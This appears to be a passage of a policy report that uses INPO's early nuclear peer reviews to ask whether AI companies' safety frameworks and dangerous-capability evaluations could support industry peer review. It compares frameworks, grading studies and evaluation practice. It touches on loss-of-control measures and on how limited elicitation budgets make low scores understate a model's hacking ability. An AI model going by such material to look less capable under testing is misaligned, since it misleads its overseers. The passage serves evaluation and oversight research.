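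The team examined the utility's head office only incidentally and said little about it. None of the six areas covered emergency preparedness either, although INPO had a separate division helping utilities with their emergency plans. These were odd gaps so soon after Three Mile Island. This is only one report, but the team seems to have concentrated on what a visitor could see at the plant.

### How the criteria changed

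INPO soon began revising its criteria. Documents released by the NRC (2020) include a 103-page copy marked up with changes as of 17 August 1982, little more than two years after the first official evaluation. NRC records show that a separate set for construction projects existed by that September, when Consumers Power proposed using it at its unfinished Midland plant in Michigan. According to *INPO and the industry* (1985), INPO expected that by the end of 1985 it would have evaluated most operating plants at least four times and done 21 construction evaluations. The drafters therefore had many chances to learn which criteria worked.

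INPO's early objectives resemble WANO's present ones more than one might expect. In 1981 INPO wanted plants to "Optimize equipment reliability and performance", which is close to WANO's present objective for equipment. The number of objectives also hardly changed, from 45 at Cooper to about 50 on WANO's 2023 list. The scope did change, from six areas to 15, which now include emergency preparedness.

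Guidance on how people should behave came late. In 1979 the Kemeny Commission told the industry to change its attitudes dramatically. But INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* builds on several related documents, and it dates the earliest, on professionalism, to March 1989. Others followed on leadership in 1994, human performance in 1997 and decision-making in 2001, before INPO addressed safety culture itself.

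INPO issued another edition of the criteria in May 2005. That August, after 25 years of judging plants on excellence in performance improvement, INPO wrote in its guidelines that recent experience had shown the need for a clearer definition of it. WANO revised its version again in 2019 to make it easier for members to use (WANO 2019). INPO also dropped its original plan to evaluate every plant annually. The average gap between evaluations was about 17 months by 1991 and is about two years now.

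The NRC cut back some of its own checks while INPO was still revising its criteria. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress, is the source of the 17-month figure. It found that in 1982 the NRC had cut back one type of special inspection, in which six to ten experienced inspectors examined a plant's management controls, because INPO was doing similar evaluations. The marked-up criteria date from the same year.

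The NRC kept its other inspections, thousands a year, and in 1991 the auditors found no sign that it was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own. NRC staff told them that INPO's findings were "very general" and that the regulator's inspectors at each plant already knew about any significant safety problems. By then, INPO's criteria had been in use for a decade and still gave the regulator little it could act on, though they may have helped managers a great deal.

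In 1980 the utilities began working through INPO to agree on numerical indicators of plant performance, so that managers could set goals and compare results. INPO complained in a 1989 letter to the NRC that the regulator was using such indicators to rank plants and pressure them. An AI body that collected test scores purely for learning could expect a regulator to use them the same way.

INPO's rough start didn't discredit it within the industry. *The Nuclear Industry and Its Regulators*, a 1986 study for the NRC by International Energy Associates Limited, drew on interviews with people at 14 utilities and several other organisations. Most interviewees wanted industry bodies such as INPO to do more. Many worked for INPO members, so they were hardly neutral, but they had also been subject to its early criteria.

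### The start-ups' doubts

INPO developed its criteria around large, conventional reactors, and some companies building other kinds aren't sure they want them. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reported on 9 April that several start-ups were reluctant to join INPO. Nine companies were in a federal pilot programme that aimed to have new reactors sustaining fission by 4 July, and only one of them, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join within the year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy did not commit to joining but left the possibility open, and the other four gave no answer.

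Aalo came closest to objecting to the criteria themselves. Its adviser Jimmy Glotfelty said that adapting INPO's model to smaller reactors "brings questions that need careful consideration". But the reason he gave for waiting was that Aalo didn't yet know how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors. In the meantime, the company would keep using INPO's best practices. None of the start-ups publicly named a criterion it couldn't meet.

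Money may matter as much as fit. Most companies exploring new reactors have never built one. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers haven't seen the savings INPO can bring and are more likely to regard it as red tape. Established operators have seen those savings, since recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, according to INPO's Jeff Place.

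Place conceded that INPO had developed around large reactors, though he said it had also helped get a next-generation reactor running in China. INPO was inviting newcomers onto a committee where they could influence how it works. He also described recruitment more positively, saying that 11 suppliers were in the programme, seven more companies had confidentiality agreements with INPO and another five were in early talks.

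Both sides may be right about the fit. WANO describes its performance objectives as suitable for "all technologies", which is plausible because even a tiny reactor needs reliable equipment and competent operators. The detailed criteria under those objectives are more likely to fit badly. For example, a requirement about handing over the control room between shifts would need rewriting for a reactor with almost nobody on site. It took more than four decades for many companies to arrive with such different reactors. AI criteria written for chatbots could fit badly within a year or two, once developers were mostly releasing agents that work for hours without supervision.

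### The nuclear industry in 1979 and AI companies now

The United States had roughly 70 power reactors in service when INPO was founded. The first had started up in 1957, but most dated from the 1970s, and Cooper had been in commercial operation for seven years when INPO's team arrived. So the criteria drew on about two decades of experience across the industry and much less at a typical plant. INPO's later reputation suggests more experience than this, but AI companies have far less, since ChatGPT is four years old. Millions of people use AI models every day, which produces plenty of experience, but developers often replace a model within months, so much of that experience is with systems that will soon be out of use.

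Reactor designs weren't standardised in 1979 either. International Energy Associates Limited found that American utilities had built mostly one-of-a-kind plants, which limited how much they could learn from each other. The Cooper report gives a rough idea of the problem. Of the 77 recommendations in the 19 significant-event reports INPO had issued by August 1981, 26 didn't apply to the Cooper plant.

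Unlike AI models, each nuclear plant stayed much the same from one visit to the next. INPO had to write criteria loose enough to cover many designs, but a team returning to Cooper after a year or two would have found the same reactor and could have checked whether the tags were smaller. The leading AI companies build broadly similar models, which should make common criteria easier to write, but a returning team would find that the models it had asked about were no longer in use.

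In 1979, engineers understood reactor physics well but had a poor understanding of the people who ran reactors. The control room at Three Mile Island met nearly all the human-engineering standards of its day, and those standards turned out to be inadequate. The inquiries that followed agreed that utilities needed better staff and training, but their detailed recommendations weren't fully compatible. INPO began while experts still disagreed, which should encourage anyone who wants to start early on AI. But the nuclear industry had already written criteria that a dangerous control room could pass, and anyone writing criteria for AI should take that as a warning.

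Even so, someone drafting criteria for nuclear plants had a lot to work from. Utilities had to report events to the regulator, and *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experience* (Mays, Haried and colleagues, 1982) is an annual report on American plants for 1980. An engineer who found a stuck valve could usually work out why it had stuck. AI developers can often reconstruct what a model did, but they have much more trouble explaining why or predicting whether a new model will do the same.

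Federal regulation also made an unfinished set of criteria less dangerous. Every plant INPO visited had a licence and faced federal inspections, so the NRC's rules often covered subjects INPO hadn't yet written about. No federal agency licenses frontier AI models, and the state laws leave companies to design much of their own risk management, so a subject missing from the AI criteria could easily be missing from every other set of rules too.

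The motives of nuclear utilities and AI developers are more alike. INPO's founders believed that one more accident could ruin them all, and 35 chief executives attended its workshop on managing for safety in May 1980. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" would likewise damage the whole industry's reputation. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has an interest in the argument, but it seems right. However, Trout also describes AI developers as in an existential race for market share. Most American utilities in 1979 had local monopolies, so sharing their best practices with INPO didn't help rivals take their customers.

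Many critics object to comparing AI with nuclear technology, citing AI's fast and uncertain development and disagreement about its risks, among other differences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, many of them about weapons and treaties. Hatz replies to the critics that a comparison can be useful even when a policy wouldn't transfer, because we learn something by finding out why it wouldn't. It makes sense to approach INPO's early years the same way.

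INPO's history gives good support for starting early on practices that some AI companies already follow and that an experienced visitor would recognise. A new body could copy INPO fairly closely by making a few pilot visits, using criteria openly marked as preliminary, and planning a thorough revision within two years. It should also ask governments and insurers to keep their own checks in the meantime, because the NRC dropped some of its own so quickly. INPO's history gives much less support for setting a maximum score on a dangerous-capability test. INPO's first reviewers compared plants with the best existing practice, and for many dangerous-capability tests nobody yet knows what the best practice is.

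INPO's reviewers may be the hardest part of its approach to copy. INPO could make do with half a set of criteria because its teams knew what a well-run plant looked like, and it could recruit from a navy that had been operating reactors since 1955. An AI equivalent would have no older, stricter organisation to recruit from, except perhaps in computer security. A reviewer judging how a company tests for loss of control would probably have learned the job at one of its competitors, within the past few years, using methods that were still changing.

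## How far AI companies' safety practices agree, and how outsiders have scored them

INPO's founders set out to find what the best nuclear plants did and spread it to the rest. Someone doing the same for AI would probably start with the companies' safety frameworks, because they are the easiest part of the companies' practice to compare from outside. The frameworks cover much the same subjects but agree much less on when a model becomes dangerous, how to test for the danger and what the company must then do. Outsiders have graded them several times and given low marks, but it is less clear what those marks mean.

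### Agreement on the headings

METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by December 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted how many of the frameworks contained each of nine elements. One element is a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a company thinks a model would pose a severe risk and need stronger protection.

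| Element | Frameworks that contain it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of released models | 12 |
| Some form of oversight, internal or external | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of the model itself against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| When and how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
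| Testing that tries to draw out a model's full ability | 7 |

Six companies have all nine elements in the table: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an Emirati firm. Their overlap looks like a good basis for common criteria, but the six companies that signed September's White House accord share only the first four elements. That group includes Nvidia and xAI instead of Microsoft and G42. Nvidia's framework had no capability thresholds and no conditions for halting a release, and xAI's had no conditions for halting development. Neither covered how often to test or how to draw out a model's full ability. The signatories therefore agree least on testing and on when to halt development or release, which matter most when a model turns out to be dangerous.

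The companies didn't arrive at these headings separately, either. METR had already proposed the general design, and the Seoul commitments outlined roughly what companies should cover. California law now also requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds, and the European Union's code of practice calls for measurable risk tiers. A shared template would still help reviewers find what they need in each document, but it is weak evidence that experienced people at rival companies independently reached the same view of good practice.

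### Disagreement on the details

Nearly all the frameworks with capability thresholds have one for biological weapons, so that threshold is a fair basis for comparing them. METR's collection of extracts shows how differently five companies had defined it by December 2025.

| Company | Whom the model would have to help | How much help counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | It would "significantly help" them make and use a weapon |
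| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful" help with a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | Extra expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI |
| Microsoft | Someone of medium skill for a known threat, or an expert for a new one | "Meaningful uplift" |
| Meta | Low-skilled to highly skilled groups, depending on the weapon | The model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |

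Suppose testers find that a new model would save a biology graduate months of work on a known threat, and that a competitor's free model already offers the same help. OpenAI compares the new model with the tools available in 2021, so the competitor's model makes no difference and the new one may well cross OpenAI's threshold. It might not cross Meta's, because it doesn't uniquely enable anything. A reviewer could therefore reach opposite findings at the two companies from identical test results, even if each company applied its own framework correctly.

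The companies' frameworks also cover different risks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon all had a threshold for AI that automates AI research, but Meta's framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Cohere, a Canadian developer, concentrated on more ordinary harms, such as malware and unlawful discrimination. Most companies described their thresholds in words, while xAI and Magic, a small coding company, relied heavily on benchmark scores. Microsoft defended its wording by saying that understanding of these risks was still "nascent and evolving". That is honest, but the wording would give a reviewer little to hold Microsoft to.

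The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the leading developers' own industry body, acknowledges that companies also test models in different ways. Their choice of method depends partly on their resources and on what they expect the model to be able to do, and the resulting evidence varies in strength.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five frameworks with international risk management standards and found that the required responses differ as well. Anthropic linked each threshold to a set of protections. Meta linked its risk levels to decisions to release a model, not release it or stop development. Microsoft assessed a model before and after adding safeguards, and could weigh the remaining risk against the model's benefits. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer made some of the final decisions with the chief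 executive, while other companies gave the equivalent job to a committee or a group of executives. Some of this variety is reasonable, because Anthropic makes little besides AI while Microsoft makes many other products.

### What older standards could add

In an Oxford memo, Ziosi and colleagues consider whether the frameworks could borrow from older industries. They mainly compare them with ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk, but also with a version for AI and more specialised standards for things such as medical devices. These standards define risk criteria by the likelihood and severity of harm. In aviation, a catastrophic failure should occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft.

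The AI frameworks set thresholds by what a model can do and seldom connect them to the likelihood or severity of harm. As a result, nobody can tell whether a company's top threshold for cyberattacks represents the same amount of risk as its top threshold for biological weapons. Ziosi and colleagues also found little explanation of why companies chose particular thresholds or how they combine several test results into a judgement about risk. Anthropic was among the more open, explaining that it loosely modelled its levels on the US government's safety levels for handling dangerous biological materials.

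In some respects the frameworks are ahead of the standards. Several companies run a low-effort preliminary test and start a fuller assessment only if warning signs appear. Some have channels for reporting serious incidents, or invite outsiders to attack their safeguards. General risk standards rarely include any of these. The standards are also abstract, and ISO reviews them only every five years. They even define risk differently. ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", while the medical-device standard defines it as a combination of the probability and severity of harm.

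A drafter could therefore take a good deal of structure from the older standards, such as a requirement to justify each threshold and record how it affected a decision. People who understand the models would still have to set the thresholds.

### Twelve companies and 65 criteria

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposed grading the frameworks from A to F, using seven criteria and 21 indicators. In December 2025, a team of researchers scored each of the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria and wrote more than 100,000 words of explanation and suggestions.

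The criteria came from an earlier paper that adapted risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the whole process. Each criterion has a checklist. For example, one criterion is whether the company has defined, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area of risk. Meta scored 75 percent on it for describing the catastrophes it wanted to prevent. Google DeepMind scored 10 percent because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase.

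The scale runs from 0 for no mention to 100 for an exemplary commitment. A company that says it "will" do something scores higher than one that says it "may consider" it. One researcher scored three of the areas and another scored governance, then two more checked the scores for consistency. They revised the scores until few disagreements remained, so the final scores can't show how often two people scoring the frameworks independently would agree.

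Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, G42 with 24, Meta with 21 and Google DeepMind with 20. The other seven companies scored between 8 and 18 percent, and the median was 18. No company reached 50 percent in any of the four areas. The researchers disclose that their organisation helped write G42's framework, which is awkward given that G42 came third.

Comparing these scores with METR's count shows that frameworks covering the same topic can differ widely in what they commit to. METR found something on the timing and frequency of tests in nine of the twelve frameworks, but seven of the twelve scored 10 percent or less for committing to a regular schedule. At least four companies must therefore have addressed the topic while committing to almost nothing useful. Anthropic scored 100 percent because it set its schedule by both elapsed time and growth in computing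 power. Naver, a South Korean company that scored poorly overall, got 90 percent for promising to test every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold.

The two teams also seem to have read some passages differently. METR didn't count xAI among the companies with conditions for halting development. The December researchers gave it 50 percent, a top score shared by four companies, for its policy on pausing development, although they complained that xAI had promised only that it "may" shut a system down. The teams' definitions weren't identical, so this isn't a clean test of whether reviewers reach the same judgment. Still, two careful teams read a short public document and formed different impressions of whether xAI had promised to stop, and a visiting reviewer would have to settle that before judging anything else.

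The study's most useful number is probably its "peer ceiling" of 54 percent, the score a company would get if it copied the best provision any company has for each criterion. An invented example with three companies and three equally weighted criteria shows how to calculate it.

| Criterion | Company A | Company B | Company C | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests its models on a fixed schedule | 90 | 25 | 10 | 90 |
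| States a numerical limit on risk | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Has outsiders check its safeguards | 0 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Average | 30 | 20 | 20 | 55 |

In this example, the best company scores 30 out of 100 and the median is 20. But a company that combined A's testing schedule, B's risk limit and C's outside checks would score 55. The other 45 points are for commitments that none of the companies has made.

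The ceiling of 54 percent is probably a little too high. Scorers are sometimes too generous, and taking the highest of twelve scores tends to select those errors. Provisions written for very different companies also might not work together. Even so, the ceiling is three times the median, and the whole difference comes from wording that at least one company has already published.

### Frameworks and conduct

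All of these scores rate documents, so a company that promised a great deal would do well even if it ignored its promises, and one with a short framework would do badly even if its testing were excellent. xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document where developers normally publish them. It also removed specific capability thresholds that had been in its draft framework from the final version. By then, Grok 4's hacking ability had already exceeded the draft's limits.

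Companies also earn points for having a provision, even if it is a poor one. A company could set a precise threshold far too high, or hire an auditor who knew little about AI, and still get most of the points. Process criteria generally have this weakness, and in this case no assessors were on site to notice such problems.

A company can also withdraw a firm promise. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, scored highest in the December study, which assessed version 2.2 and gave it one of the highest marks for its commitment to pause training if its safeguards weren't ready. On 24 February 2026, within about three months of the study, Anthropic replaced that version with one that dropped this commitment, one of the framework's strongest. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company made the change mainly because it expected to fall behind if it slowed down alone.

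### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is meant to assess companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute is a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. This fourth edition of the index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Five companies answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't, and neither did xAI, for the first time since the first edition.

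Seven outside experts assigned the grades. They included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; David Krueger, who helped set up the UK AI Security Institute's research; and Robert Trager, who directs Oxford's AI governance initiative. Each graded only the domains that suited their expertise, on a scale from A+ to F.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
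|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

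Existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, is the weakest domain. The reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the top three companies. Those companies earned slightly better grades mainly for their research and their support for outside researchers. In risk assessment, the reviewers complained that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Anthropic's framework received credit for promising outside reviews, but a reviewer in the same edition marked the company down for having "no independent audit".

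The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as the voluntary system eroding before governments had replaced it. These changes make the frameworks a weaker basis for criteria. METR found in December that all four companies had conditions for halting both development and release, but by the following summer the panel thought all four had retreated. They may have moved in the same direction and so still agree with each other, but on a weaker commitment.

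A peer-review body would want to know how often the seven experts agreed, but the institute publishes only average grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. The experts could also weight the indicators within a domain however they liked, so two of them might give the same C for different reasons. Their comments suggest some differences. On the governance of Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, some found too little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower at those companies.

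Small differences between graders can change a company's overall grade. OpenAI averaged 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3, so it received a C, although the report's text has C+ in one place. At most seven people graded each of the six domains. If three or four of OpenAI's individual grades had been one step higher, it would have kept its C+ from the previous edition and no decline would have been reported. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is far too large to be explained by such small differences.

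The index and the December study rank some companies differently. The study put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the index put Google DeepMind well ahead overall. The study attributes such differences to its scoring only explicit commitments, while other assessors also count things such as published research. That is reasonable, but it means a company's rank depends partly on what the grader thinks safety practice includes. The index counts whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. An industry writing its own criteria would probably leave both out.

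The two exercises are not fully independent where they agree. For safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute took its indicators from SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, and grouped them under the same four headings as the December study. SaferAI staff also helped write the Oxford memo. A single approach to risk management has therefore shaped much of the outside criticism. That approach may well be right, but three low scores are weaker evidence when their criteria are related.

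The institute admits it can't observe much of what matters most. It has no good evidence on how much companies spend protecting their models from theft, and it thinks its method may undervalue safety culture. A visiting team with access to staff and records could assess both better if it had suitable criteria.

### How often experts agree on quality

There is little evidence on whether AI safety experts would agree on a grade. Some comes from an experiment in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), designed to measure how well AI models can judge proposals for safety research. This required a reliable set of human judgements to compare the models with.

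Baig and colleagues recruited ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. An AI model wrote 135 research proposals, three for each question, and four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues checked whether a researcher in one pair preferred the same proposal as the researchers in the other pair. Comparing across pairs avoided counting agreement that came from the discussions themselves.

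At first the researchers agreed 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Discussion alone didn't help, but agreement rose to 68 percent when a researcher reported strong confidence afterwards. Baig and colleagues then kept only confident judgements in which the two proposals were at least two points apart, and limited how often any proposal could appear. For the remaining 92 pairs, they estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77 percent of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 percent.

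The 77 percent agreement rate therefore applies to the easier cases, after a good deal of filtering. The researchers were strongly confident in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons in the main analysis of the discussion stage. A reader commenting on the forum version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

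Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the reasons for disagreement. In 17 percent of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent one didn't know about earlier work. More care would fix many of these. Closer reading wouldn't resolve the 23 percent in which the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work on other models, or the 21 percent in which they put different weight on qualities such as importance and novelty.

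Research proposals are harder to judge than most of what a peer reviewer would look at, because a proposal is a guess about what might work. A reviewer can check whether a company tested its model before release. The proposals were also judged by ten fairly junior researchers rather than a visiting team with two weeks on site. I expect much better agreement on whether a test took place, and perhaps something closer to the TASTE figures on whether it was a good test. An AI peer-review body could run the same experiment cheaply on its own criteria by sending two teams to the same company and comparing their findings before the teams talk to each other.

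### Why the scores are low

The December researchers deliberately chose ambitious criteria and say that low scores may be natural for such a young field. They did not score any airline or nuclear utility on the same scale, so nobody knows how an established industry would score. A score of 18 percent is low compared with 100, but 100 may not be a realistic target for a public document.

The peer ceiling divides the missing points into two groups. The ceiling minus the study's median gives the points missing for provisions that another company has already written, and 100 minus the ceiling gives the points missing for provisions that no company has.

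| Area | Median score | Missing, but a competitor has it | Missing everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16 | 31 | 53 |
| Analysing risks | 17 | 22 | 61 |
| Treating risks | 21 | 33 | 46 |
| Governance | 20 | 55 | 25 |
| Overall | 18 | 36 | 46 |

The study gives lower ceilings for risk analysis in some places, but only the 39 percent used here fits its overall figure of 54.

Most of the shortfall in governance comes from companies not adopting known practices. Governance includes who makes decisions, who oversees them and what the company discloses, and other industries have long experience with all three. A drafter could assemble reasonable governance criteria from existing frameworks. Companies might resist some of them, but they could hardly argue that nobody knows how to comply.

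In risk analysis, by contrast, most of the missing points are ones that no company earns, and some of the criteria may require things that AI developers can't yet supply. No company expressed its acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity. An airline regulator can set a limit per flight hour because aircraft have flown for an enormous number of hours and investigators have counted the failures. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so an AI company's limit would be mostly guesswork. Collman and colleagues similarly say that people building a bridge can estimate fairly well how badly the project could go, but that such estimates often aren't possible for frontier AI. A reviewer could ask a company to state a limit and explain it, but it would be unwise to fail the company because the limit seemed too high.

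Some of the low scores do seem to come from immature science. The median score for measures against a model escaping its developer's control was 6 percent, and the best company scored only 30 percent. OpenAI described the behaviour it wanted, such as a model being unable to carry out certain tasks on its own, but gave no measurable test for it. Borrowing a criterion from another industry wouldn't help much, because no other industry has had this problem.

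Other practices are missing at every company for reasons that have little to do with science. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, a promise they could make immediately and that auditors in other industries would regard as elementary. None had committed to a procedure for finding kinds of risk that weren't already on its list. Nobody knows how to do that reliably, but a company could at least set aside time for open-ended testing and record what it found. Criteria for both practices would be quite easy to write, and a reviewer could use contracts and test records to check whether companies met them.

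## Whether model evaluations are sound enough to be a requirement

A visiting reviewer could probably confirm within a day, from a developer's records, that the developer had tested a new model for dangerous abilities. Working out what the results mean would take much longer. Evaluators now agree fairly well on how to run a test and what to report, and criteria could reasonably require both. They agree much less on how hard to try to draw out a model's abilities during a test, or on what score indicates danger. A low score is also weak evidence of safety, which is a serious problem for any criterion that lets a model pass by scoring low.

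The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The AI model starts on the network with an objective and has to work out for itself how to complete a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Suppose a developer uses a similar test to decide how tightly to restrict a new model.

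### The threat

The developer has to decide who might misuse the model and for what, such as a criminal with modest skills who wants to break into a company's network. Few people dispute that specialists should help write this scenario. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (July 2024) lists this advice first.

The comparison is harder to agree on. The developer could ask how much the model adds to what the criminal can already do with a search engine, or simply what the criminal can do with the model. The Forum prefers the first approach in many, but not all, cases. The companies haven't settled on a common starting point, as their thresholds for biological weapons show.

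Evaluators also have to choose a target for the model to attack. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and released only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model did significantly better than its predecessors on multi-step attacks. But the simulated networks were vulnerable, and the journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. A developer worried about hospitals with old software would therefore learn more from this test than one worried about banks.

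### The tasks

Evaluators agree that the developer should define the ability it wants to measure before choosing tasks, and explain why the tasks measure it, but they often disagree about whether particular tasks do. In "capture the flag", a common hacking test, the model exploits a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. The Frontier Model Forum advises outside reviewers to ask whether such exercises test real attacking ability or just puzzle-solving. Similarly, a quiz about dangerous pathogens may mostly measure knowledge of microbiology.

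An added difficulty in evaluating biological risk is that nobody can safely test the whole threat. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three main methods: fixed sets of questions or tasks, probing by experts, and controlled studies comparing people who use the model with people who use other resources. A controlled study comes closest to measuring how much a model helps someone, but a fixed set of questions is far easier to repeat for each new model.

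*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how well researchers choose tasks. Its 29 expert reviewers examined 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark, from six leading research conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78 percent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Just over half of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers intended. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16 percent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

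These were academic benchmarks, and few of them measured dangerous abilities. Companies' private tests may be better, but outsiders see too little of them to be sure. In the same study, two reviewers independently assessed each of 46 papers using the same form, and their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Answering set questions about a published paper is easier than much of what a visiting team would do.

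A well-made benchmark can still miss how a model behaves in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evaluation gap" and cites a study of models that researchers had adjusted to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

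### Drawing out the model's ability

The developer has to decide how much help to give the model, including which tools it can use, what software manages its work, and how long it can keep trying. Evaluators usually measure that length in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. These elicitation choices can change the result more than anything else in the test.

AISI often expresses a model's hacking ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 80 percent of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the same recent model had a time horizon of about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million. No model AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a developer that stopped testing at 10 million might have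 concluded that no available model could complete the attack.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect in other subjects. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger compute budgets than usual on five benchmarks and let the models submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain over the largest budget in common use.

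| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
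| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The results behind the averages for the first two benchmarks vary widely, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains also depend on the starting token budget. AISI's summary of the work reports a gain of about 25 percent for software engineering because it starts from 1 million tokens instead of the larger budgets in the table.

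Hacking is one of the subjects in which extra budget helps most, probably because a model can check whether its attack worked and try again. McFadyen and colleagues also used AISI's results from 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study of seven models on The Last Ones and a simulated industrial plant, found no plateau either. Each time the budget was multiplied by the same factor, the score rose by roughly the same amount. If a model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, that score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

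Evaluators broadly agree that during elicitation they should record every setting they try, and that they shouldn't adjust the setup on the tasks used for the final score, since that can overstate the model's ability. They disagree on how much effort is enough. A developer could keep raising the budget until scores level off, but that may be very expensive, and AISI is still working out the smallest budget that would give an informative result. Newer models also tend to gain more from a large budget than older ones, so a budget that was adequate last year may now miss more of what a model can do.

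Evaluators also need to decide whether to test every model with the same setup. Identical conditions make comparisons fairer, but a setup that suits one company's model may hold back another's. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says the choice depends on the claim the test is meant to support. It recommends fixed conditions for comparing two models, and the strongest setup a capable user could reasonably assemble for estimating the most a model can do. This is sensible advice, but a peer-review body would want both the comparison and the estimate, and one test can't easily provide them.

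### The score

The Last Ones seems simple to score because a computer can record how many of the 32 steps the model completed. Many other tests are harder to score, and even automatic scoring can be badly wrong.

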